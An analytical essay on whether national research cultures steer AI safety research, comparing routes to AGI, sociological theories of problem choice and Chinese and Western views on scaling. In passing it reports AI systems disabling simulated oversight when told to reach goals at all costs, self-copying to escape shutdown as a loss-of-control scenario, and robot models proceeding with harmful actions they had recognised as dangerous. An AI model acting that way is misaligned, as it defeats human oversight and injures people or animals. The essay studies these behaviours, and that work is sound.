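# How national research cultures shape which AI safety problems get studied

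## Three routes to general AI and the safety problems tied to them

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. The field has more open problems than researchers, so researchers have to choose which to study, and their choices may differ between countries. Money or regulation could explain such differences. A cultural explanation is that researchers in different countries expect different kinds of AI and therefore worry about different failures.

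A national research culture here means the habits that a country's researchers share. It covers what their teachers train them to build, which tests reviewers expect in a paper, and what kind of work wins jobs or prizes. It doesn't refer to national character, since a roboticist who moves from Shenzhen to Boston enters a new research culture with the same temperament.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human abilities across most intellectual tasks, though researchers have not agreed on the exact wording. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, require at least human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman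 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to a similar definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because the term "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion.

A company could reach AGI under a purely cognitive definition without ever building a robot, but not under a definition that includes walking and grasping. A definition can therefore favour one route before anyone has run an experiment. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is also ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a label that fits many systems already on sale.

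### How each route is supposed to produce generality

Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to AGI: models built on large amounts of data and computing power, embodied models, and brain emulation (reported in Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*). His scheme is adequate for organizing the discussion here.

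Scaling means training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. Its main product is the language model, a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text. The network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, it predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Developers then refine the model with further examples and rewards for good answers. The breadth of the task is supposed to make the model general, because a network that predicts text well on every subject must learn the patterns behind the text, and a larger network with more data should learn more of them.

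Embodied AI perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Chinese usage also includes simulated bodies. A language model has to infer a word's meaning from its relations to other words, whereas an embodied system can connect the word to things it has seen and handled. Proponents expect general intelligence to come from this contact with the world, which also supplies new data as long as the system keeps acting. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents this argument with some sympathy but adds that embodiment will not lead to AGI automatically.

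Brain-inspired AI copies its structure or learning rules from the brain. A typical example is the spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) lists other features to borrow, including memory consolidation and plasticity (the ability of connections to change with experience). Imitating the one general intelligence that already exists is supposed to make the AI general too. The difficulty is that "we know very little about the brain at a computational level", as *Creating Intelligence* (2026) concedes even though it favours a biologically plausible design.

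The routes also mix. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expects language models to serve as the brains of robots.

### Misgeneralization, loss of control and physical harm

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Developers train a neural network on examples and rewards because they cannot write an intention into it directly. The network may learn something else that would have earned the same rewards.

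One result is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

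Pursuing a wrong goal skilfully is different from acting incompetently in unfamiliar surroundings, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls "capability misgeneralization". A better model of the world should reduce capability misgeneralization, but it could make a wrong goal worse, because the system would plan more competently towards it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, for example because it copied itself to other servers before its operators could shut it down. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. They found that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think human extinction is a plausible outcome.

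Physical harm is injury or damage that an AI system causes through a machine, such as when a robot swings a microwave door into a cat. It is hard to prevent in homes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites cluttered rooms, ambiguous instructions and untrained users, and warns that an action may look right but be physically wrong. According to *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a slight deviation in a robot's path can injure someone.

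### One household robot and three experiments

Suppose three researchers receive the same commercial robot, which clears the kitchen after dinner. It follows a design that *Butter-Bench* (2025) describes, in which a language model plans the work and a second model carries out each step. Engineers call the second one a vision-language-action model because it turns camera images and short commands into arm movements.

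The scaling researcher would first suspect that the robot has learned the wrong goal. If the bin stood beside the back door in every training kitchen, the robot may have learned to carry scraps to the door instead of the bin, and nobody would have noticed. The researcher could test this as in the CoinRun experiment, by moving the bin and watching what the robot does. If it carries the scraps neatly to the back door and leaves them on the floor, it has misgeneralized, whereas dropping the plate would be a failure of competence.

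Langosco and colleagues formalize this judgement by comparing two probabilities. The first is how likely the observed path would be if a goal-seeking system had produced it, averaged over many possible goals. The second is how likely it would be if a mechanism without goals had produced it. Misgeneralization means that the system earns little reward and the first probability is higher. They also tested a remedy by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent much better at pursuing the coin itself. The company might therefore only need to vary the kitchens used in training.

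The result would be less clear in a real kitchen. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that a wrong goal often leads to a failure of capability in practice. For example, if a robot leaves scraps at the door because it has the wrong goal and then slips on them, it just looks clumsy.

The same researcher would also test for early signs of loss of control by ordering the robot to stop halfway through a job. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory cases in which models, instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. In the kitchen, the researcher would give the planner a strong reason to finish the job and record whether it obeys the order to stop.

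A roboticist would look first at what a robot arm might hit, spill or set alight. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests similar dangers in simulation. It uses 91 hazardous household scenes based on housing and product safety standards and on insurance surveys, so its definition of harm includes property damage. In each of these scenes, the only safe response is to decline the instruction. Another 12 scenes contain no hazard, so a robot cannot score well by refusing everything.

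In one scene, a cat is in the path of a microwave door. When asked about the risk, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that closing the door was dangerous. When it controlled the robot, it planned to avoid the cat but closed the door and hit the cat. Ten of the twelve models that could both answer questions and control the robot judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, yet only two refused in more than 70% of the trials. Across all twelve, 37.4% of the trials ended in harm. The simulator does not model heat or breakage, so "harm" here means that the robot reached a dangerous arrangement of objects.

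The brain-inspired researcher would start from the robot's lack of concern for the people around it. Suppose the robot is washing up while someone is locked out on the balcony in winter. Will it stop and break a pane to free them, even though nobody has told it to? In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this problem at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They based it on the story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in.

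Their agent moves on a grid. It earns 1.00 for reaching a target and loses 0.01 for every step, and no outside reward depends on vats or people. The agent can fall into a vat and stay trapped, which gives it experience of the other figure's position. The program uses that experience to estimate how good or bad different situations are. It then uses the estimates to compute a penalty for side effects and an incentive for empathy, and adds both to the agent's reward.

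| Layout | Measure | Target reward only | With penalty and empathy terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the direct path | Vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat on the direct path | People rescued | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the path | People rescued | 0% | 99.8% |

In the middle row, an agent without any empathy term rescued nearly everyone because smashing the vat happened to open a shortcut. It differed from an agent with an empathy term only in the layout where the person was off the path. As with the moved coin, good behaviour during a test may have a cause that disappears when the layout changes. The balcony experiment would therefore need a version in which the robot has to take a detour to rescue the person.

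Tong and colleagues call the agent's motivation to be kind intrinsic, but they wrote the empathy term into the reward themselves, so it is unclear how much of the kindness is the agent's own. The grid is also much simpler than a real kitchen.

### The causal chain and where it could break

The cultural explanation amounts to a chain of causes:

**route → imagined machine → imagined failure → research problem → funded papers**

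Research communities that expect general AI to come from scaling imagine a very capable software system and fear that it will pursue the wrong goal or escape control. They run experiments on misgeneralization and find funders with similar expectations. Where researchers expect general AI to come through embodiment, they imagine a robot among people and write papers about collisions and burns.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, shows most of the chain in a single document. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that the current way of building AI will continue, and they plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concentrate on misuse by people and on misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They classify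 harm that a system causes without realizing it as "mistakes", which they leave to standard safety engineering. The cat and the microwave door would probably fall into this category, but the reason they give for setting mistakes aside is severity. They consider only harms on the scale of humanity, and they judge mistakes less likely to cause them. The kind of AI they expect and the threshold of harm they set both narrow the agenda, and we can't tell from the document alone which narrows it more.

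The first link in the chain could break if people build a machine for reasons unrelated to AGI. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, says the benefits that Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI, at a time of labour shortages, include growth, economic and military power, and "possibly" AGI. Hannas and colleagues, in their summary of *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, likewise mention "additional, pragmatic reasons" for China's varied research. A city short of workers would buy robots whatever its scientists thought about the route to AGI, and using those robots would lead to research on robot accidents.

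The link between the type of machine and the type of failure already looks weak, since one kitchen robot raised three different worries. Misgeneralization isn't specific to scaling either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it for any learning system, and the CoinRun agent was a small game-playing network. In a robotics test, Chang and colleagues also found a problem that scaling researchers study. They classed 16.3% of their harmful trials as "alignment failure", meaning that the model showed signs of recognizing the danger and went ahead anyway.

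Researchers may also fear a failure but not study it, because they lack a method or a robot, or because they trust engineers in another department to deal with it. Belief in a route is only one influence on what they study. Funders and regulators can also pay for work on one problem and ignore another that researchers consider just as urgent. Funding may even lead researchers to profess belief in a route. Once a government offers money for embodied AI, a roboticist has good reason to describe ordinary work on grasping as a step towards AGI.

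Even if every link in the chain held, the difference would not necessarily be a national one. The CoinRun researchers worked mostly at British and German universities. A German institute ran the household-hazard experiment on American and Chinese models, and a Beijing laboratory built the vat. If robotics laboratories everywhere study collisions, a country with many of them will publish many papers on collisions. The country's mix of disciplines would explain this, leaving little for a distinct national research culture to explain.

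## How sociologists explain which problems scientists choose

Sociologists use the term *problem choice* for how scientists come to work on one question rather than another. Few have studied it in AI safety, though Ahmed and colleagues have examined that community. Research on other sciences goes back to the 1930s and suggests several ways a shared outlook could lead scientists to a research topic. It also gives good reasons to be suspicious of cultural explanations for national differences.

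### Practical needs and public visions

In 1938 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England*. Readers mostly remember it for the claim that Puritan values helped science win respect, but Merton preferred the chapters on economic and military needs, where he asked what had drawn scientists towards particular problems. *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007) describes his two sources of evidence. Merton used 6,034 entries in the *Dictionary of National Biography* to find that more of the elite were taking up science. He then analysed about 2,000 articles that the Royal Society's journal printed between 1665 and 1702 to see what they worked on.

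One of Merton's main examples was longitude. A ship's captain could find latitude from the height of the sun, but finding longitude required knowing the time at some fixed place, and no clock kept good time at sea. The moon's position among the stars could serve as a clock if astronomers learned to predict it. So a shipping problem became a problem in astronomy and then in mechanics, and Newton worked on a theory of the moon's motion. Urgency alone didn't produce the theory. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton, points out that Newton first needed the framework of his *Principia*, and that the accuracy of astronomical measurements still limited him.

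In Merton's account, scientists take a general problem from society, and work on it then uncovers narrower problems that they pursue for scientific reasons. He thought the narrower problems accounted for most short-term shifts of attention, and he was unsure how much the outside pressure had mattered. Shapin (1988), in *Understanding the Merton Thesis*, quotes Merton's admission that "much the same distribution of interests" might have arisen without that pressure.

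China's labour shortages could play the part of the longitude problem, and questions about grasping and collisions would be the narrower problems that follow.

Governments also have to decide what a technology is for. These decisions draw on what Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a publicly shared picture of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. In *Containing the Atom* (2009) they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and so had to be contained. The South Korean government saw nuclear power as "atoms for development", and its 1972 constitution directed the state to promote science and technology for the national economy.

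Officials decide which hazards deserve rules and money based on how they picture the technology, and researchers then find those hazards easier to study. One sign of the difference between South Korea and the United States is the legal limit on liability for a nuclear accident. South Korea set its limit at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million, in 1975. Even after an increase to 50 billion won in 2001, it remained far below the American total of $10 billion. A low limit presumably gives companies less reason to find out how bad an accident could be. But Jasanoff and Kim studied policy and regulation, so the link from officials' decisions to research topics is an inference.

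It is also hard to show that a public shares a picture. The media researchers Gamson and Modigliani found that American media seldom used the mushroom cloud during a decade that included the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim call this finding misleading, arguing that a Google image search returned about 40,800 mushroom clouds and that people can connect bombs with reactors without seeing the image. They may be right, but if a count of newspaper images can't weaken the claim that the public shares this picture, it is unclear what evidence could.

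### Training, instruments and careers

Scientists in the same country can still work in very different ways. In *Epistemic Cultures*, Karin Knorr Cetina (1999) compared high-energy physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with molecular biologists at laboratory benches. An *epistemic culture* is the set of practices that a research community shares for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge.

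The physicists study particles only through the signals from a detector, so they spend much of their effort understanding the detector itself, including its noise and blind spots. The biologists, who handle their material all day, usually respond to a failed procedure by varying it until something works, without investigating why it failed. Knorr Cetina named both habits in the title of a paper, *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*.

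Her account suggests that a community will favour problems that its usual methods can turn into accepted evidence, although she didn't set out to explain problem choice. For example, a group that trains game-playing agents can move a coin in the game and rerun the test, but a group without a robot can't measure how hard a robot arm strikes a person, however much its members worry about the danger. However, she compared disciplines rather than countries, and CERN's physicists come from many countries. By this reasoning, a robotics laboratory in Beijing may have more in common with one in Munich than with a language-model company in the same city.

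For *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988), the anthropologist Sharon Traweek compared particle physicists in two countries, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and at KEK, a Japanese accelerator laboratory near Tokyo. The American groups built their own detectors and kept altering them, while the Japanese groups worked with industrial firms, which built detectors meant to last. Physicists learn during their training what a good detector looks like, and once they have a detector, it limits their choice of experiments for years.

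Traweek's is probably the cleanest of these national comparisons, but it is lopsided. She understood how the Japanese physicists thought "to a lesser extent", according to a Los Angeles Times review, *‘Beamtimes’ a Look at Little World of Studying Big Ideas*. Japan's physicists also started from a different position. American occupation troops destroyed the country's cyclotrons in 1945, and Low (2006), in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*, calls the later founding of an Institute for Nuclear Study in Tokyo a milestone for experimental physics. People who have had to rebuild a field may want durable equipment regardless of their culture.

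In *Styles of Scientific Thought* (1993), the historian Jonathan Harwood gives careers a central role in explaining why American and German geneticists studied different problems between 1900 and 1933. The Americans concentrated on how genes are inherited and where they sit on the chromosomes, while many Germans wanted to know what genes do in development and evolution. American universities were expanding and could hire specialists in genetics. German universities created few new chairs, so ambitious geneticists had to compete for general chairs in botany or zoology, where broad interests helped. Harwood includes such institutions in what he calls a national style, but an economist could describe the same mechanism as career incentives.

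He also found a division among the Germans. Those he called "comprehensives" sought synthesis, while the "pragmatics" were more at ease with specialized and practical work such as plant breeding. In a report on a research stay in Berlin, Harwood connects the two outlooks with social class and schooling. The comprehensives had absorbed *Bildung*, the ideal of broad self-cultivation prized by the educated middle class. The pragmatics were closer to the graduates of newer, more modern schools, who had less reverence for *Bildung* and fewer objections to commercial or technical careers. This explanation is cultural in a fairly strict sense, because it traces a scientist's taste in problems to values learned in youth, but it doesn't distinguish one nation from another.

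### Research that nobody does

Culture could also show in what scientists don't study. "Undone science" is research that some groups want but institutions ignore or don't fund. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) combined four field studies of it.

For one study, Gwen Ottinger volunteered with environmental groups in California and Louisiana that helped people living beside refineries and chemical plants. The residents used cheap samplers, known as buckets, to collect air over a few minutes, for example while a plant was flaring gas. To measure general air quality, regulators sampled for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. When activists announced that a 2001 sample contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, officials could answer that a sample of a few minutes doesn't measure an average. The residents' samples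 prompted Shell to monitor the air in the town of Norco, but Shell also looked at long-term averages, and the question of whether short peaks make people ill remained unanswered.

In Louisiana, experts relied on a technical standard to decide which measurements were relevant, and the standard left out questions about peaks. Nobody had to forbid the research or even dislike it for this to happen. A standard for household robots could have a similar effect if, for example, it covered collisions with adults but had no test for a robot that ignores a cry for help.

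Fear can also keep scientists away from a subject. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they had decided not to do. Formal bans explained some of these decisions, but more often the researchers had become cautious after seeing activists or others attack a colleague. One worked with mice and fruit flies but not primates, to avoid attracting animal rights activists. Some alcohol researchers avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because the public strongly associated treatment with abstinence. Kempner chose her fields to show the range of such experiences, so we can't infer from the interviews how common they are. Nor can we compare countries, since everyone interviewed worked in the United States.

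People may also disagree about whether a gap exists. Sahra Gibbon interviewed supporters and staff of a British breast cancer charity and found that very few of the women involved wanted to influence what its scientists studied. One wing of the movement thought environmental causes of the disease were neglected, while much of the rest considered them a distraction. So a foreigner may notice a shortage of Chinese papers on loss of control, or of American papers on robots in care homes, but the shortage is undone science only if someone wants the research and fails to get it done.

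### Why a national difference may not be cultural

An old objection to the idea of national styles is that it presents stereotypes as explanations. For example, it is circular to conclude from many Chinese papers on robots that Chinese researchers are practical, and then to cite their practicality to explain the papers. Merton came close to this problem when he attributed the motive force of Puritanism to "sentiments", a concept Shapin traces to the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto. Sentiments were unobservable states of mind behind both words and deeds, so an observer could detect them only through the words and deeds they were supposed to explain. Anyone who explains research topics by national culture therefore needs evidence of that culture other than the topics themselves.

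An average can also hide differences within a country. Merton counted 42 Puritans among 68 scientists in the early Royal Society, a high share in a country where Puritans were a minority, but 26 of the scientists were not Puritans. The geneticists Harwood studied disagreed along class lines. Martins applied Harwood's categories to the English geneticist William Bateson and found several of the same traits in his letters. The South Korean government had to promise $300 million, plus annual fees, to a region that would accept nuclear waste, so at least some South Koreans needed persuading that nuclear power meant development.

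Ideas, machines and people also cross borders, so it is risky to treat countries as self-contained. The South Korean vision of nuclear power drew on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. In a grant abstract on Grantome, the historian Anne Harrington similarly asks how far holism in biology and psychology was a German phenomenon, given its counterparts abroad. Her subjects include the neurologist Constantin von Monakow, who was born in Russia and worked in Zurich.

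Money, equipment, regulation and career rewards are simpler explanations. Any of them could lead researchers in different countries to choose different problems, even if the researchers all thought alike. It makes sense to check these explanations first because they are easier to observe than a culture.

Regulation and funding don't always compete with culture as explanations. If Jasanoff and Kim are right, a government's picture of a technology helps determine how it regulates and funds that technology. A statistical comparison that held regulation and funding constant would then underestimate culture's effect, because it would remove the part that works through them. But if every budget counts as an expression of culture, the cultural explanation can't be proven wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking for situations in which culture and the other explanations predict different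 things.

### Five tests

The following comparisons can be made with ordinary evidence such as papers, grants and career histories.

| Test | Expected if national culture matters | Expected if a rival explanation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Same route, different country** | Robotics laboratories in China and Germany study different dangers | They study the same dangers, because they use similar machines |
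| **Researchers who move** | They keep their old topics at first and change slowly | They change as soon as their grants or equipment change |
| **Funding** | Topics stay the same when the money moves | Topics follow the money |
| **Common event** | Two countries draw different lessons from one accident | They draw the same lesson once we allow for differences in exposure |
| **Timing** | The belief about AGI comes before the research problem | The belief appears after the grant or the machine |

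Comparing countries can support one part of the causal chain while undermining another. Papers about collisions from both China and Germany would link the topic to robotics but not to a particular country. A difference between the two countries would be more interesting, provided the laboratories have similar robots and legal duties. Otherwise the equipment or the law could explain the difference.

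Researchers often move to another country because of the topic they want to study, so comparing one person's work in two places may not isolate the effect of national culture. In an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, the physicist Tuneyoshi Kamae recalls studying the motion of protons inside the nucleus at KEK. He then went to Berkeley and Stanford to work on a new kind of particle detector, and later became involved in X-ray astronomy. Kamae describes cultural differences between Japanese and American physics, but the detector was one reason he moved, and the Stanford laboratory was itself turning towards astrophysics under its director, Burton Richter. A useful study would need to cover many such careers, preferably including those of people who moved for family or political reasons.

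Kempner's interviews show that scientists can abandon a topic while its funding stays roughly the same. They did so out of caution, though, so a change that funding can't explain isn't necessarily due to culture. Even when topics seem to follow funding, only the vocabulary may have changed, because researchers can rewrite a grant application in a week and continue the same experiments. It is safer to compare what they built and measured. And since a doctoral project takes years, a real change of direction may appear in print long after the budget that caused it.

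Jasanoff and Kim argue that Americans and South Koreans responded differently to the same event, the Three Mile Island accident, because the two countries had different imaginaries. They make the same argument about Chernobyl. But in 1979 South Korea had one nuclear power reactor in operation and the United States had dozens, so the accident raised a larger practical question for Americans. South Koreans also did not simply ignore the accident, since national newspapers ran articles on the safety of the country's own plants within about a week. A fair test would compare countries with similar exposure, or at least compare the kinds of question people asked as well as how alarmed they were.

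Timing is the most important evidence for whether beliefs about AGI steer safety research. If a roboticist argued in 2010 that intelligence needs a body and began to study collisions ten years later, the belief could have led to the choice of problem. If the argument first appears in an application to a new robotics programme, the programme is the more likely cause. Even when the belief came first, it may not be the cause, because a doctoral supervisor may have passed on both the belief and the topic. Research can also shape belief: in Shapin's reading of Merton, a sentiment that motivates action is also an effect of that action, and a decade of building robots may well convince someone that bodies are essential. Dated papers, lecture notes and grant applications are better evidence than researchers' recollections, since people tend to remember their path to a subject as neater than it was.

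## What researchers in different countries say about the route to AGI

A cultural explanation of why Chinese and American researchers study different AI dangers has to start from a difference in belief. If both groups expected AGI to arrive by the same route, that expectation couldn't explain why the dangers they study differ.

Hannas and colleagues make the fullest case that countries differ in their approach to AGI in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, published in January 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that big American and European companies have bet on language models and crowded out other research, while the Chinese state supports several routes to AGI at once.

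### The Chinese critics

Hannas and colleagues quote ten senior scientists at Chinese institutions. Zhu Songchun is the most hostile of them to language models, and he founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) on the premise that they are a dead end. He compares China's progress with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He thinks they have no cognitive architecture and can't reason causally or mathematically, so adding parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network) will not produce AGI.

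Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also rejects the route. He thinks that only a system that mirrors the brain's structure and the mechanisms of evolution can be truly intelligent. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, does not expect a model to become truly intelligent just by growing from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions.

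Others on the list are much more favorable to scaling. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu, one of China's leading language-model companies. He believes the scaling law, a rule of thumb that a network's power grows with its size, data and computing resources, "still has a long way to go". He doubts that it guarantees AGI, and he wants to give the models bodies and borrow ideas from the brain. Huang Tiejun, whose three paths to AGI were described earlier, also expects the scaling law to hold. But he objects that a language model draws its abilities from a fixed store of data, whereas a robot gains new ones by acting. He would combine all three paths.

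Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences think interacting with the world would help language models progress towards AGI. They also want to replace backpropagation, the computationally intensive algorithm that works out how each connection contributed to an error, with learning rules closer to those of nerve cells. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, complains that language models are inefficient and understand the physical world poorly. He also criticizes how they split text into pieces, which is harder in Chinese because it is written without spaces between words. This last criticism is the only one in the collection with an obvious national element.

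Tang and Huang expect larger models to keep improving but doubt that size alone will be enough to reach AGI, while Zhu thinks further growth is irrelevant. Counting all three simply as sceptics is misleading. Someone with Tang's views has good reason to worry about very capable language models as well as robots.

Public statements are also imperfect evidence of what people believe. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, an essay that covers Huang among others, cautions that savvy scientists avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that some may repeat a message on instruction. Its author thinks they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership hasn't settled. Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI in May 2023, and Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, called for multiple paths in March 2024. Several of the scientists spoke after both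 calls, so they may have been following an official line. Zeng's statement is better evidence of conviction because it dates from October 2022, before either call.

### How the study chose its papers

To check the statements against published work, Hannas and colleagues searched CSET's collection of scholarly literature for papers on both AGI and language models, from 2021 or later and with mainly Chinese authors. They found 35. Web searches, mostly of Chinese institutes' sites, added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on the problems that keep language models from becoming general.

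The keywords were neutral, but the expert was looking for papers about problems, so naturally the 24 papers are about problems. They show that such research exists in China, but not how common it is. Nobody ran the same search on American papers, so we also can't tell whether it is more common in China than in the United States.

Working on a technology's weaknesses doesn't imply doubt about its future, either. Several of the 24 papers look like ordinary attempts to improve or understand language models, including one on fine-tuning them with fewer resources and a survey of how they learn from examples in a prompt. Yang Zhilin, who co-wrote one paper from 2021, later founded Moonshot, a company that trained a language model with a trillion parameters.

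The sample is narrow as well. BIGAI appears on ten of the 24 papers, and Zhu's name on at least six. Institutions in Beijing account for 57 of the 75 Chinese affiliations, or 76%. Hannas and colleagues note that several of the scientists they quote also wrote papers on the list, which they take as a sign of sincerity. That seems fair, but the overlap also means that the papers add less evidence than an independent sample would.

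### Chinese companies that scale

Many Chinese companies openly pursue AGI with language models. *Does China care about AGI* (Chan, 2026) collects their leaders' public statements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Yang named his company Moonshot after his ambition to reach AGI. In a speech that an American chief executive could have given, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty and that he expects a superintelligence that improves itself to follow.

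Liang seems to have kept to his goal. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026), he told investors at a four-hour meeting that DeepSeek would not compete for consumer traffic or business revenue. That report rests on a transcript of uncertain origin, and Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* describes its source only as a PDF "claiming to be the transcript". The company's finances also suggest that he kept to his goal. Liang funded DeepSeek entirely from his personal wealth until the spring of 2026. The Information reported that June that the company had then raised $7.4 billion because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. DeepSeek presumably thinks that more computing power will help.

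The clearest view of these companies comes from a January 2026 summit in Beijing, where Tang, Yang and researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke. ChinaTalk published an abridged translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Tang recalled that in 2019 his Tsinghua laboratory paused its work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, although it was doing well internationally in both, and moved everyone to large models. For 2026 he planned to "keep scaling" and look for new paradigms.

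Tang's reservations about scaling were mostly about cost. He said a developer might increase its training data from 30 terabytes to 100 and spend one or two billion for very little return. Hannas and colleagues accurately present him as an advocate of embodied AI, but his plan makes embodiment depend on first building a good enough language model. The models would learn to combine sight, sound and touch, then to carry out long tasks on phones and computers, and only then enter the physical world.

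Yang is also hard to classify. He told the summit how Moonshot had doubled the amount its models learn from each piece of text and kept the training of its trillion-parameter model stable. But he also insists that scaling takes "taste" as well as computing power, according to Caixin's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026).

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave the summit an account almost opposite to CSET's. In his experience, Chinese researchers prefer problems they know can be solved. They readily take on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, because others have shown that it works. Fewer will try long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. Yao attributes this to culture as well as the economic and business environment. If he is right about culture,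 it draws Chinese researchers towards scaling and away from the alternatives.

Chinese companies' emphasis on efficiency may also reflect a shortage of chips rather than their beliefs about scaling. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve customers, which left little for research. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Chan attributed the Chinese interest in efficiency and in the physical world to limited computing power and capital, as well as to Beijing's priorities.

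### Doubters in the West

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known critic of the scaling route. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he predicted that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). Fortune (2025) contrasted this with forecasts by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun wants to build world models instead. These learn to predict how a machine's surroundings will change, including in response to the machine's own actions, so that it can compare plans before it acts. Huang and Zhang ask for something similar.

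Other views that Hannas and colleagues found in China also have Western counterparts, some of them in their own introduction and notes.

| View | In China | In the West |
|---|---|---|
| Language models lead away from AGI, or nowhere | Zhu Songchun | François Chollet, then at Google |
| They are useful as one part of a larger system | Huang Tiejun | Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher |
| AI must learn how the physical world behaves | Zhang Yaqin | Yann LeCun |
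| AGI is coming into sight | Eddie Wu | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI |

Hannas and colleagues concede that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of international experts, which they attribute to both groups facing the same problems and talking to each other. Their stronger claim is that Western doubters exist, but commercial interests have made it hard for American academics to pursue anything other than language models. Chollet complained in 2024 that these models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

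Funding has since become less one-sided. David Silver, the lead author of the paper on the Go program AlphaGo, has raised $1.1 billion for a company that relies more on learning from rewards than on human data. The figure comes from Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary that promotes BIGAI's approach as a distinctively Chinese path. In support, it cites Silver, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who all made their names in the West.

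### What the surveys measured

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to yield AGI. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were academics. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

Even without answers by region, these figures set a lower limit on how many North Americans doubted scaling. If the 24% of respondents who did not call success unlikely were all in North America, doubtful North Americans would still make up 29% of the sample, or 55% of the North Americans in it. So a majority of them must have doubted scaling, provided that the people who answered this question had the same regional mix as the full sample. They may not have, because respondents could skip topics.

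The survey question concerns whether scaling would be sufficient, so Tang could have answered "unlikely" and still continued to train larger models. It also covers all current approaches, not only language models. Allowing for these limits, the Chinese critics CSET cites would be in the majority of a mostly Western sample.

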